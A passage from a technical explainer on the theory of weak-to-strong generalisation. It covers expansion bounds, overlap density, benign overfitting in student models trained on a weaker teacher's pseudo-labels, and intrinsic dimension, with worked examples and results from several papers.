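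If a robust student is wrong about many unlabelled inputs, it is also wrong about their labelled neighbours, which raises d. In the example with scattered errors, a student that gets every group right has d = 0.2, and the bound is zero. If it called one whole group negative, it would disagree with that group's four correct labels instead of its one wrong label. This would raise d to 0.32 and the bound to 20%, which is exactly the share of unlabelled reviews it would get wrong.

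### Checking the condition on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews with a crude teacher. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and skipped the review otherwise. It labelled only 6% of the reviews.

Two students, both linear classifiers, learned from these labels. The first used word counts. It copied the rule exactly on the labelled reviews and called all the others negative, so its accuracy was 50.1%, although the same kind of classifier reached 84.9% with true labels. The second used features from SentenceBERT, a pre-trained language model, and reached 81.8%, compared with 89.4% with true labels. The students differed mainly in which reviews their features made similar.

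To measure expansion, the researchers used paraphrases as neighbours. For example, the rule wrongly labels a negative review positive when it contains the sentence "Watching it was an incredible burden". Replacing "incredible" with "horrible" preserves the meaning, but the rule then labels the review correctly. They generated such pairs with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4. Finding the set with the worst expansion is computationally intractable, so they trained the SentenceBERT student five times on different subsets of the labels and took the lowest value of c they saw.

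| Labelled reviews | Teacher's error | Measured c | Disagreement | Bound on student's error | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

(The disagreement and the student's error are the worst of the five runs. The bound comes from the tighter version of the theorem.)

The bound predicts correction for the negative reviews but doesn't guarantee any for the positive ones, and the results were consistent with this. The student did slightly better than the rule on positive reviews too, on average over the five runs, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. For unlabelled reviews, the bounds were 37% for negatives and 33% for positives, and the student's highest error rates were 16% and 29%.

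These results are encouraging, but they cover only a few predictions on one dataset. The five students may also not include the worst case for c. And the researchers left out the term for inputs where the student isn't robust, so the numbers in the table are lower than the full theorem would give.

### Co-training and self-training

The idea is much older than weak-to-strong generalisation. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) classified web pages using few labelled examples. Each page has two "views", the words on the page and the words in links to it. In co-training, a classifier that uses one view labels pages to train a classifier that uses the other. If the two views are independent among pages of the same true class, the first classifier's mistakes have no pattern that the second could learn.

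Lang and colleagues show that this is a special case of their theory. Count two pages as neighbours if they are identical in the student's view. The student can't tell neighbours apart, so it is automatically robust, and independence gives c = 1 and q = 0. The tighter bound then becomes

student's error ≤ (d − α) / (1 − 2α).

A student that disagrees with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher is wrong makes no errors. The same holds for the 25 reviews with scattered errors, because knowing a review's group doesn't help predict whether its label is wrong. Independence is a very strong assumption for real data, and expansion replaces it with a condition that can hold to varying degrees.

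The other ancestor is self-training, where a model learns from pseudo-labels that it or an earlier version of it produced. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, analysed it with a similar expansion assumption. In their theorem, as Lang and colleagues restate it, the pseudo-labels must be wrong on less than a third of each class, and any set of wrongly labelled inputs must have a neighbourhood more than three times its own size. If the expansion factor is c, then

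new model's error ≤ [2 / (c − 1)] × error of the pseudo-labels + [2c / (c − 1)] × share of inputs with a neighbour of a different true class.

When neighbours always share a true class, an expansion factor of 5 halves the error. In this theory, training enforces robustness because the new model has to minimise an objective that penalises different answers for neighbours. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) reports that experiments with a generative adversarial network, a model that produces synthetic data, supported the expansion assumption.

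That theorem doesn't fit the film reviews well. Applying it would mean counting every unlabelled review as an error, and the rule left 94% of the reviews unlabelled. Even among the labelled positive reviews, the measured expansion from wrong labels to right ones was 0.32, and the theorem requires more than 0.49.

### Learning hard patterns from easy ones

Expansion requires wrongly labelled inputs to have correctly labelled neighbours but doesn't explain where those neighbours come from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) propose that these neighbours are inputs with two kinds of evidence.

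An *easy pattern* is one that both models can use, such as the word "incredible". A *hard pattern* is one that only the student can use, such as the remark "I forgot to check my phone". An input may contain only an easy pattern, only a hard one, or both. Inputs with both are *overlap* inputs, and their share of the data is the *overlap density*.

The teacher labels an overlap review correctly because it contains "incredible". The student trains on that review with its correct label and learns that the remark about the phone indicates a positive review. It can then classify a review that contains only the remark, where the teacher would have to guess.

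The student's gain should then come mostly from hard-only inputs. Suppose these inputs make up 40% of the data, the teacher gets half of them wrong, the student gets a tenth wrong, and the two are equally accurate on the rest. The gain is 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.1), or 16 percentage points.

Shin and colleagues adapt the expansion theorem to this case, with correctly labelled overlap inputs as the good set and wrongly labelled hard-only inputs as the bad set. If ε is the teacher's error on hard-only inputs, a robust student satisfies

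student's error on hard-only inputs ≤ ε + disagreement on hard-only inputs − 2cε × (1 − disagreement on correctly labelled overlap inputs).

If the teacher guesses on hard-only inputs, a student that is always right disagrees with it on half of them. When that student also accepts all the right labels on overlap inputs, the bound is 1 − c, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless c exceeds 0.5.

This bound depends on how well the overlap inputs connect to the hard-only ones, not on the overlap density. The case that density matters is a separate, less formal argument that the student can learn hard patterns only from overlap inputs and needs enough of them.

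**Finding overlap inputs.** Real data doesn't come with patterns marked, so Shin and colleagues estimate the overlap in two steps, without true labels:

1. They sort the inputs by the teacher's confidence and look for a sudden change in the scores. Inputs below it count as hard-only, because the teacher has little to go on.
2. For each remaining input, they measure how similar its features are to those of the closest hard-only input. High similarity suggests that it contains a hard pattern too, so it counts as an overlap input. The rest count as easy-only.

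The estimates vary a lot between datasets. The method classed about 77% of the inputs as overlap on a set of Amazon reviews, but 13% on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs with scrambled words.

The main experiment used EleutherAI's teacher and student on 19 of EleutherAI's datasets and trained only a linear layer on fixed features. For each dataset, the researchers built training sets of equal size in which the share of overlap inputs ranged from none to all. Student accuracy generally rose with that share. In the best cases students approached the strong ceiling, but they could do worse than their teachers where overlap inputs were scarce or hard to detect. The trend was similar on nine datasets where the teacher was a combination of simple rules and the student was a small neural network.

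More accurate labels could also explain these results. Overlap inputs replace other inputs, including those on which the teacher was least confident, so a larger share of overlap probably also means more accurate labels. On HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning dataset, the method found about 2,960 hard-only inputs and only 500 easy-only ones. A student trained there without overlap inputs would get mostly unreliable labels, so poor performance would not be surprising.

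Shin and colleagues ran a better test on synthetic data, where they controlled the patterns directly. They compared overlap inputs with easy-only ones, whose labels should be just as accurate. Adding overlap inputs improved the student, mainly on hard-only test inputs, where adding easy-only inputs did not help despite their accurate labels. In another synthetic test, they replaced some of the overlap inputs with easy-only ones to imitate detection errors. Replacing a few did little harm, but at about 30% the student relied too much on the easy patterns and its accuracy fell substantially. So the mechanism works on synthetic data built to contain these patterns, but on real language data its effect has not yet been separated from that of label accuracy.

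They also used the method to choose where to collect data. They split each language dataset into a source with 90% detected overlap and one with 10%, and an algorithm gradually learned which source to draw from. On Amazon reviews and a dialogue comprehension dataset, this produced better students than random sampling. They don't expect it to help when overlap inputs are very rare or the detection is noisy.

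### Where the account predicts failure

When **errors fill whole neighbourhoods**, c is zero or close to it, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any correction. A teacher that misjudges a whole group of similar inputs will produce such errors, and more pseudo-labels from the same teacher won't help, because new members of the group get the same wrong label. Even if the teacher mislabels only a majority of the group, the student spreads the errors to the inputs that the teacher got right, as the bottom row of the first table shows.

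A student can have the wrong notion of similarity. Suppose its features group reviews by film instead of by opinion, and one group contains three positive and two negative reviews. Even if the teacher labels all five correctly, a student that gives one answer per group gets two of them wrong. The bound of Wei and colleagues accounts for such errors in its second term, which grows with the share of inputs that have a neighbour of a different true class. A student can also make the opposite mistake and treat paraphrases as unrelated, as the word-count classifier did with the film reviews. Swapping "incredible" for "horrible" changed its answer, so right labels on one wording had no effect on wrong labels for another.

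Making a student more robust therefore helps when neighbouring inputs share a true label and most of them have the right pseudo-label. Otherwise, it can turn correct answers into wrong ones.

If easy and hard patterns never occur together, the student sees hard patterns only in inputs that lack the easy patterns the teacher relies on. In the model of Shin and colleagues, the teacher's labels on those inputs carry no information about the hard pattern, so the student can't learn it from them, however many it gets. Adding hard-only inputs to their synthetic training data did not help the student. Adding easy-only inputs would leave this student at roughly its teacher's level, since it would only get more practice at what the teacher can already do.

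## How can a student that fits every wrong label still predict well?

In the similarity account, a student corrects a wrong label by not fitting it. But large networks can fit almost any set of labels, and a student that trains for long enough will usually fit its teacher's mistakes too. It may still beat its teacher, because fitting a wrong label on a training input doesn't necessarily make it repeat the mistake on a new one. Fitting every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predicting well on new inputs is called *benign overfitting*.

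### Where the wrong labels go

Suppose a teacher labels ten reviews as positive (1) or negative (−1) and gets three of them wrong. The student has a tone feature, equal to 1 or −1, that always matches the correct label. It also has ten private features, one for each review. Each equals 1 for its own review and 0 for every other review, including new ones. A private feature could be an unusual phrase that appears in no other review.

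If the student gives tone a weight of w, the private features have to make up the difference between w × tone and the label. That takes a private weight of size 1 − w for each correctly labelled review and 1 + w for each mislabelled one. Minimum-norm interpolation therefore minimises

w² + 7(1 − w)² + 3(1 + w)²,

which gives w = 4/11, or about 0.36. A positive review with the right label scores 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and a positive review with the wrong label scores 0.36 − 1.36 = −1, so the student fits all ten labels. But a new review contains none of the ten odd phrases. Its score is just 0.36 × tone, which always has the right sign.

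Weight on tone helps the student fit seven labels at once, while weight on a private feature helps with only one. The three mistakes have nothing in common, so the student has to memorise each one separately, and what it memorises doesn't appear in new examples.

This can easily fail when the mislabelled reviews share a feature. Suppose the three mislabelled reviews are all positive, and the student also has a length feature that equals 1 for those three and 0 for the other seven. The student can then use length to fit the three mistakes together. The minimum-norm weights become 0.71 on tone and −1.29 on length, so a new long positive review scores −0.57. The student still fits every training label, but the overfitting now causes errors on new reviews.

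Real features are rarely private. But when a model has far more features than training examples, and most of those features vary only a little, the low-variance features of one example, taken together, are almost unrelated to those of any other, so they can serve as a private feature. Bartlett, Long and colleagues studied when this makes overfitting benign for regression in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2020), and Muthukumar and colleagues (2021) did the same for yes-or-no classification. In the benign case, the signal lies in a few high-variance directions, and the model fits the label errors using a very large number of low-variance ones.

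The key quantity is the *effective rank* of the features, which is the sum of their variances divided by the largest variance. Wu and Sahai use a result from Bartlett and colleagues for the case where the effective rank is much larger than the number of training examples. In that case, minimum-norm interpolation gives the student weights that are almost proportional to the sum of label × features over the training examples. The terms in this sum add up along directions that consistently agree with the labels and mostly cancel along directions that agree only by chance.

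### A teacher close to guessing

A real teacher's mistakes have a pattern, unlike the three mistakes in the ten reviews. In Wu and Sahai's setting, the teacher is a fixed linear rule that the student could copy exactly, yet the student still does better than the teacher.

They give each model two kinds of direction. A few *favoured* directions have high variance and all the others have low variance. Three exponents describe how the features scale with n, the number of true labels. The table gives a worked case with n = 1,000:

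| Quantity | Formula | Strong student (p = 2.5, q = 1.25, r = 0.25) | Weak teacher (p = 2.2, q = 1.5, r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | n^p | 31.6 million | 4.0 million |
| Favoured directions | n^r | 5 | 3 |
| Favoured directions' share of total variance | n^−q | 0.018% | 0.003% |
| Variance of each favoured direction | n^(p−q−r) | about 1,000 | about 32 |
| Variance of each other direction | close to 1 | 1 | 1 |

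(The exponents must satisfy p > 1, 0 ≤ r < 1 and 0 < q < p − r.)

All the features follow Gaussian distributions, and the true label is the sign of the coordinate along a single favoured direction. Each of the teacher's features is a rescaled copy of one of the student's, and a feature that is favoured or low-variance in the teacher is the same in the student. Both models' features therefore include the true direction, but it stands out more in the student's.

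Both models train by minimum-norm interpolation. The teacher fits n true labels, and the student fits N = n^u pseudo-labels, where u is greater than 1. Each pseudo-label is only the sign of the teacher's score.

To find the student's accuracy, Wu and Sahai split its score for a new input into two parts:

score = survival × truth + contamination × noise.

Here "truth" is the value of the true direction, rescaled to have variance 1, and "noise" is an independent random number with the same variance. *Survival* measures how much of the true signal is left after both rounds of training, and *contamination* measures everything else. The student's accuracy depends only on their ratio:

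accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(survival / contamination) / π.

A ratio of 0.1 gives 53%, a ratio of 1 gives 75% and a ratio of 10 gives 97%.

The plain-sum rule shows where the two parts come from. The pseudo-labels agree with the true direction slightly more often than chance. This agreement grows in proportion to N, and the student multiplies it by that direction's high variance. Chance agreement with any other direction grows only like √N, but there are millions of other directions, and together these chance agreements make up most of the contamination.

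The teacher's own mistakes are consistent, so they also add up in proportion to N, but they lie mostly along low-variance directions. In the worked case, the student gives such a direction a thousand times less emphasis than the true one, relative to how strongly each appears in the pseudo-labels. The student could copy its teacher only by putting large weights on low-variance features, whereas minimum-norm interpolation chooses the weights with the smallest norm that fit the pseudo-labels.

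### The threshold theorem

Wu and Sahai prove their main theorem under the assumptions above and three limits on the exponents:

- u < q + r, which means that the effective rank of the student's features exceeds the number of pseudo-labels.
- q_weak + r_weak > 1, which is the same condition for the teacher and its n true labels.
- u < [p + 1 + q + r − (q_weak + r_weak)] / 2. They need this for technical reasons but believe it is close to necessary.

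Then, as n grows, the student's error tends to 0 if

u > q_weak + r_weak − min{1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r)},

and tends to 1/2 if u is below that threshold. The teacher itself tends to guessing whenever p_weak + 1 is less than 2(q_weak + r_weak).

In the worked case, the teacher's accuracy approaches chance because 3.2 is less than 3.4. The student's threshold is 1.7 − min{0.75, 0.5} = 1.2, and the upper limit on u is the lower of 1.5 and 1.65. The student therefore succeeds with between n^1.2 and n^1.5 pseudo-labels. For n = 1,000, that is about 4,000 to 31,600, ignoring constants.

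In this range, principal component analysis, the standard method for finding high-variance directions without labels, fails to recover the favoured directions from the inputs. The student must therefore learn them from the pseudo-labels, even though each label is barely more accurate than a coin toss.

The teacher still isn't needed with these two models, because the strong baseline also succeeds. By Wu and Sahai's theorem for true labels, the strong model's error on n true labels tends to zero when p + 1 − 2(q + r) is positive, and here it is 0.5. But they show that the baseline fails for other choices of the exponents. One example is p = 3, q = 1.8 and r = 0.3 for the student, and p = 2.3, q = 1.5 and r = 0.2 for the teacher. Both models' accuracy then approaches chance when they are trained on n true labels, but the student succeeds with between n^1.9 and n^2.1 pseudo-labels. For n = 1,000,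 that is roughly 500,000 to 2 million. The teacher is useful here because it can produce far more labels than the n it was trained on, and the strong model needs a large number of labels more than it needs accurate ones.

N true labels would be better than N pseudo-labels. Wu and Sahai check that the strong model would succeed with N true labels whenever it succeeds with N pseudo-labels.

Wu and Sahai also ran simulations with n = 50 and up to about 160 pseudo-labels, in one setting where the theorem predicts success and one where it predicts failure. The results matched both predictions, but where the student succeeded, its accuracy rose gradually instead of jumping. A simpler student that averages the examples of each class did significantly better than the interpolating one. This averaging student behaves like a network after its first few steps of training, so even in these simulations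 fitting every label was not the best choice.

The failure half of the theorem looks less secure than the success half. The proof estimates how strongly the truth shows up in the pseudo-labels from the teacher's weight on the true direction, relative to the overall size of its weights. In the worked case, this is about n^−0.35. But a feature's influence on a prediction depends on its weight times its spread, and the teacher's true direction has a larger spread than most. Allowing for this gives about n^−0.1, which is also what the accuracy formula implies for the teacher.

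With a stronger signal, the student would need fewer pseudo-labels. It would therefore still succeed with more than n^1.2 of them, but it might also succeed with fewer. The two simulations can't show which calculation is right, because they give all of the teacher's directions nearly the same variance, and in that case the calculations agree.

### Identical students, many classes and too many labels

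Wu and Sahai conclude that a strong model can't bootstrap its own performance in this setting. If the student has the same features as the teacher, the threshold is at least

q + r − [p + 1 − 2(q + r)].

The quantity in square brackets is negative whenever the teacher fails, which pushes the threshold above q + r. But u must stay below q + r, so the student never reaches the threshold. In the worked case, a student identical to the teacher would need more than n^1.9 pseudo-labels, while the theorem covers only up to n^1.6. On this account, the student gains only because its features emphasise the truth more than the teacher's do.

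This conclusion depends on the doubtful step. With the stronger signal, the twin should succeed when the number of pseudo-labels is between about n^1.4 and n^1.7, because its training emphasises high-variance directions a second time. Equally capable students can also improve on their teachers under squared error, so it would be odd if the effect were impossible here.

Suppose the task is to pick the one right class out of k. An ordinary label marks one class as right and all the others as wrong, so only one in every k inputs is a positive example for a given class. If k grows quickly enough with n, these positive examples become too sparse, and the strong model fails even when trained on true labels.

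The *multilabel* version of the task avoids this. An input can belong to several classes, and the teacher answers a separate yes-or-no question about each one. In Wu and Sahai's model, about half the answers for each class are yes, so every input is informative about every class. They prove that the student succeeds under the same conditions as with a single yes-or-no question, even if the number of classes grows with n.

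They also argue, less formally, that the student can use these answers to pick the single right class, even in some cases where the strong model would fail if trained on the same number of true single-class labels. Wu and Sahai see this as a reason to use *soft labels*, the teacher's scores for all the classes, when they are available. Unlike a single-class label, a soft label indicates how plausible each wrong class is. The benefit depends on having many classes, because with a single yes-or-no question, training on the teacher's scores instead of its answers changes only the constants.

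Every result so far needs the data to leave most of the student's weights undetermined. Once pseudo-labels far outnumber features, the student has no easier way to fit them than to learn the teacher's rule, and Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate its teacher from that point on. In the worked case, this means far more than 31.6 million pseudo-labels, so there is a wide gap between the end of the theorem's range and the start of imitation.

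They expect that imitation can also start much earlier. Suppose the teacher's mistakes lie in a direction that has more variance for the student than most directions but less than the true one. With a moderate number of pseudo-labels, the student would learn mainly the truth, and with more it would also learn the mistakes. They haven't proved either prediction, but the second seems more relevant to real models.

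### How much the assumptions matter

The most important assumption is that the teacher's low-variance directions are also low-variance for the student. This ensures that the student plays down most of the teacher's mistakes, but the assumption need not hold for two language models. If a misleading pattern is faint in a small model and prominent in a larger one, the larger model will learn the mistake more readily than the small one did.

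The student can reach perfect accuracy only because the true label is assumed to depend on a single direction. The student suppresses low-variance directions whether they contain errors or part of the true signal. Suppose the true label depends on a favoured direction and a low-variance one, with 80% of the signal's variance in the favoured one. In the limit, the student learns only the favoured part, so its ratio of survival to contamination levels off at 2 and its accuracy at 85%. Wu and Sahai acknowledge that real tasks rarely line up with the principal directions, and they expect real students to move between intermediate levels of accuracy instead of jumping from chance to perfect accuracy.

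The Gaussian assumption simplifies the accuracy formula. Uncorrelated quantities that are jointly Gaussian are also independent, so the contamination acts as symmetric noise and a single ratio determines the accuracy. In real data, the contamination could be worse on the inputs where the true signal is faint. Wu and Sahai think they could extend the proof to other distributions without heavy tails, so this assumption is probably the least worrying.

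The teacher's accuracy falls to chance only in the limit of large n, and it can approach that limit very slowly. In the worked case, the teacher's ratio of survival to contamination shrinks like n^−0.1. Ignoring constants, the ratio is 0.5 at n = 1,000, which gives the teacher an accuracy of 65%. The ratio falls to 0.1, and the accuracy to 53%, only when n reaches ten billion. The theorem shows that a student can learn from nearly worthless labels, but it can't be used to calculate PGR for a dataset of ordinary size.

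### When memorised mistakes stay in the training set

Xue and colleagues give a more general condition for benign overfitting in weak-to-strong generalisation. It builds on their result that a student inherits only those of its teacher's errors that its principal features can express. They add three requirements:

- The ridge penalty is small enough for the student to fit any labels with its remaining, noise-like features.
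- The strong ceiling has almost no error.
- The part of the teacher's error that the student's principal features can express is smaller than the whole error by a fixed amount Δ.

When the sample is large, the student's error on its training labels is then close to zero, while its error on new inputs is lower than the teacher's by at least about Δ.

Their example with a noisy teacher, where the error fell from 0.40 to 0.16, satisfies these conditions. The teacher's labels mix the truth y with unrelated noise z, and the student's one principal feature tracks only y. But the student also has pure noise features, many more than the square of the number of training examples. Any two examples have almost unrelated noise, so the student can use these features, like the odd phrases in the ten reviews, to memorise the z part of each training label. It therefore reproduces the pseudo-labels almost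 perfectly. On a new input the noise features are different, so the memorised corrections have almost no effect.

In the general version of this example, a share η of the variance in the teacher's feature comes from the truth. The teacher's error is 1 − η and the student's is (1 − η)², so PGR is exactly η, and a better teacher lets the student recover a larger share of the gap. When η = 0.9, error falls from 0.1 for the teacher to 0.01 for the student, but when η = 0.2, it falls only from 0.8 to 0.64.

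The student in this example has no feature that tracks z, so it couldn't have reproduced the teacher's noise on new inputs. The example adds to the projection argument by showing that fitting the training labels perfectly does no further damage. The student in Wu and Sahai's theorem does have the features it would need to match its teacher on every input, which makes its success more surprising.

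The condition also corrects the similarity account. Xue and colleagues point out that in Lang and colleagues' theory, all error correction comes from underfitting. Under that theory, a student that fits every wrong label corrects no errors, but such a student may still have corrected the ones that matter.

### A nonlinear student

All these students are linear predictors on fixed features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student that learns its features by gradient descent. It is a very small network with two layers, only the first of which is trained, but its behaviour can't be reduced to linear regression.

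Each input in their model consists of three patches, like pieces of an image. Two contain signals related to the label and one contains random noise. The signals are either easy or hard. An easy signal always looks the same within a class. A hard signal can appear with either sign, like a stripe that means the same thing whether it is dark on light or light on dark.

The teacher is linear, so it gives dark and light stripes opposite scores and does no better than chance on inputs that contain only hard signals. The student's network has separate filters that can respond to dark and light stripes, and some setting of its weights would classify every input correctly. As in Shin and colleagues' account, the student learns hard signals mainly from inputs that also contain an easy one, because the teacher labels these correctly.

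**Scarce data.** When pseudo-labels are scarce, the student fits them mostly by memorising the noise patches, and it eventually fits all of them. Whether it also learns the hard signals depends on the quantity

N × (share of inputs with both signals)² × (strength of the hard signal)⁴ / (σ⁴d),

where σ is the noise level and d is the number of values in a patch. Oh and colleagues prove that above some constant the overfitting is benign, and the student's error becomes very small. Below another constant it is harmful, and the error stays above 0.12 times the share of hard-only inputs. Since the two constants don't depend on the size of the problem, the boundary between the phases is fairly sharp. Doubling the share of inputs with both signals cuts the number of pseudo-labels needed by a factor of four, and doubling the strength of the hard signal cuts it by a factor of sixteen.

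The term "harmful overfitting" slightly overstates the result. The theorem shows that such overfitting prevents near-perfect accuracy, but it doesn't show that the student fails to beat its teacher. The teacher's error is about half the share of hard-only inputs, so a student with an error of 0.12 times that share would still be much better than its teacher.

When pseudo-labels are plentiful, the signals repeat so often that the student learns them faster than it memorises noise. Oh and colleagues prove that at some early point in training, the student gives the true answer on every training input. It therefore disagrees with every wrong pseudo-label, and its error on new inputs is close to zero.

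Training beyond that point seems to worsen the student's predictions. By then the student fits the correct labels well, so they contribute little to further updates, and the wrong labels on hard-only inputs start to dominate. To fit those wrong labels, the student may unlearn the hard signals. Oh and colleagues saw this decline in their experiments but have not proved that it must happen.

The synthetic experiment shows all three outcomes. The teacher was trained on 5,000 true labels and reached 85.1% accuracy, which is about the highest any linear model could reach because 30% of the inputs had only hard signals.

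| Pseudo-labels | Value of the quantity above | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | The student fits every label and ends close to the teacher's accuracy |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | The student fits the labels and ends above the teacher |
| 20,000 | 135 | The student is almost perfect early on, then gets worse with further training |

More data therefore helps only if training stops in time. In Wu and Sahai's model, by contrast, the student always trains until it fits every label, and more pseudo-labels help throughout the theorem's range.

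Oh and colleagues also tried a version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their normal brightness to create hard signals, surrounded every digit with random noise, and joined pairs of digits that were both odd or both even. The models had to say which. The teacher was a network with one hidden layer and the student was a larger convolutional network:

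| Pseudo-labels | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gain | Standard deviation of student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | 0.7 | 1.2 |

(Gains and standard deviations are in percentage points, over five runs.)

The gain rises and then falls, in line with the theory. But only the gain at 1,000 pseudo-labels is larger than the variation between runs, and the researchers edited the images to match their theory. I think this shows that the pattern can occur with real digits, but it is little evidence that it usually does.

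### Harmful overfitting in language models

The best evidence that overfitting isn't always benign comes from the original experiments of Burns and colleagues. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. They measured this loss by comparing the final student with its best version from any point in training, chosen using true labels. This method can't be used in practice, because it needs the labels that the student is supposed to do without. It also slightly overstates the benefit of stopping early, because it picks the best of many noisy scores.

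On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point, as judged by true labels, gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end and 10 points higher than stopping when the student agreed best with held-out weak labels. Most of the benefit therefore depended on having true labels. In reward modelling the improvement was about 5 points, which is large relative to the usual PGR of around 10%.

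The accuracy often started to drop well before the student had seen all of its training data once. The student hadn't yet repeated any examples, so memorising individual labels over repeated passes can't explain the drop. It must have been learning patterns in the teacher's mistakes and applying them to new inputs, as with the length feature in the ten reviews. Low-variance directions can't make this kind of overfitting harmless.

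Burns and colleagues found more direct signs of copying. On test questions, students often agreed with their teachers noticeably more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right on 60% of the questions and its student agrees with it on 75%, for example, they must share a wrong answer on at least 15%.

These results don't contradict the theorems on benign overfitting, because Burns and colleagues trained for only a few passes over the data and weren't trying to make their students fit every label. But they do count against taking those theorems to mean that a large model can safely fit every label its teacher gives. At least some of the mistakes of real teachers lie in directions that a strong student learns easily. The same rise and fall in accuracy would occur in Wu and Sahai's medium-variance case, where the student learns the truth first and the mistakes later, and in the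 abundant-data case of Oh and colleagues.

Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. This fits the idea that a small model's mistakes are hard for a large one to express, even when it could in principle. The result is difficult to explain if capacity alone determines how much a student copies.

The confidence term, which rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, also reduced the harm from overfitting. For large gaps between teacher and student on the language tasks, stopping at the best point raised PGR by about 15 points with naive training but only about 5 with the confidence term. Changing the training objective rather than the stopping point could therefore avoid much of this harm without true labels.

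## How does low intrinsic dimension let a student average out its teacher's noise?

The original review-scoring teacher's error was all variance, and any teacher trained on few labels can have high variance even when its features suit the task perfectly. Dong and colleagues built their theory around this case, where both models can do the task well and the student beats its teacher by averaging out part of the noise that the teacher learned from its training labels.

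A student averages out its teacher's errors better when it has fewer weights to fit. Because length is unrelated to tone, the teacher's half-point errors are as random as coin tosses for the tone-only student. This student fits one weight to N pseudo-labels, and its squared error averages 0.25/N. With 100 pseudo-labels that is 0.0025, compared with the teacher's 0.25. A student with 50 weights would have about 50 times the error, because it could fit more of the noise.

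A model's *intrinsic dimension* for a task is the number of directions it needs, which can be far smaller than its number of parameters.

### Measuring intrinsic dimension

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) illustrates intrinsic dimension with a model that has 1,000 parameters. The first hundred must add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. There are only ten constraints, so the intrinsic dimension is 10, and the parameters can move in the other 990 directions without changing any of the sums.

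Nobody can count the constraints on a real network, so Li and colleagues search for the number by training. They write the network's parameters as

θ = θ₀ + Pv,

where θ₀ is the starting point, v is a list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads those d numbers over all the parameters. They then raise d until the restricted network reaches 90% of the full network's performance. Some of their results:

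| Network and task | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST digits | 199,210 | 750 |
| LeNet (a small convolutional network), MNIST digits | 44,426 | 290 |
| LeNet, MNIST with the pixels shuffled | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 photographs | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST with random labels | 959,610 | 190,000 |

Network size had little effect on intrinsic dimension, which varied by a factor of only 1.33 across 20 fully connected networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 24. Intrinsic dimension depended more on how well the network suited the task. LeNet relies on neighbouring pixels being related, so it needed almost five times as many dimensions once the pixels were shuffled.

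In the bottom row, the network needed 190,000 dimensions to memorise random labels for 50,000 images, or 3.8 per label. A real pattern fits into a few hundred dimensions, so a student confined to that many can fit the pattern but very little of the noise.

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to pre-trained language models, adding one trainable scale per layer. RoBERTa-Large needed only 207 dimensions to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, while the smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608. RoBERTa-Large needed 774 dimensions and BERT-Base 8,030 to spot duplicate questions in a dataset about a hundred times larger.

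They also pre-trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension during training. The dimension fell steadily on six datasets that pre-training never used. When they compared many existing models, the larger ones tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions. This result is less certain because the models also differed in how they were trained, and Aghajanyan and colleagues lacked the resources to train a family of models that differed only in size.

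The 90% threshold is also lenient, especially on a yes-or-no task. If the full model is right 85% of the time, the restricted one only has to reach 76.5%. Researchers now use intrinsic dimension to study reasoning too, as in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). But *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) cautions that the measurements may partly reflect quirks of a model family or dataset.

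### Three numbers that describe the two models

Dong and colleagues take from this work the idea that fine-tuning happens in few dimensions, and that a stronger model usually needs fewer. For their theorem, they define intrinsic dimension more simply, as the number of directions in which a model's features vary at all, written d_w for the weak teacher and d_s for the student. Unlike the quantity Li and colleagues measured, this number depends only on the features, so it would be the same for true labels as for random ones.

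The third number describes how much the two models have in common. Rescale each model's directions so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. Then take every pairing of a student direction with a teacher direction, square the correlation between them, and add up the squares. The total is the *correlation dimension*, or overlap for short. Geometrically, it's the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two feature subspaces. (The paper's introduction leaves out the squares, but its definition and its proof use them.)

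If the two models share ten directions exactly and are otherwise unrelated, the overlap is 10. If each has a single direction and those directions are 60 degrees apart, the overlap is 0.25. It can't exceed the smaller of d_s and d_w, and it is at least 1 if both models can express the truth exactly, because the truth is then a direction they share.

Dong and colleagues give the example of recognising a car's make. The student uses the logo, which takes few features to represent, and the teacher uses the shape of the body, which takes many. A teacher trained on few cars will learn some accidental patterns in body shape, but these have little to do with logos, so its mistakes look random to a student that uses only logos.

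### Where the teacher's noise goes

The theorem assumes that each true label equals the true value plus random noise with variance σ². The teacher learns from n such labels, where n is larger than d_w + 1, and the student learns from N pseudo-labels, where N is larger than d_s. Both use least squares with a ridge penalty that tends to zero. Because the student has more pseudo-labels than directions, it generally can't fit them all, which lets it average out the teacher's noise. Wu and Sahai's students, by contrast, had enough free directions to fit every pseudo-label.

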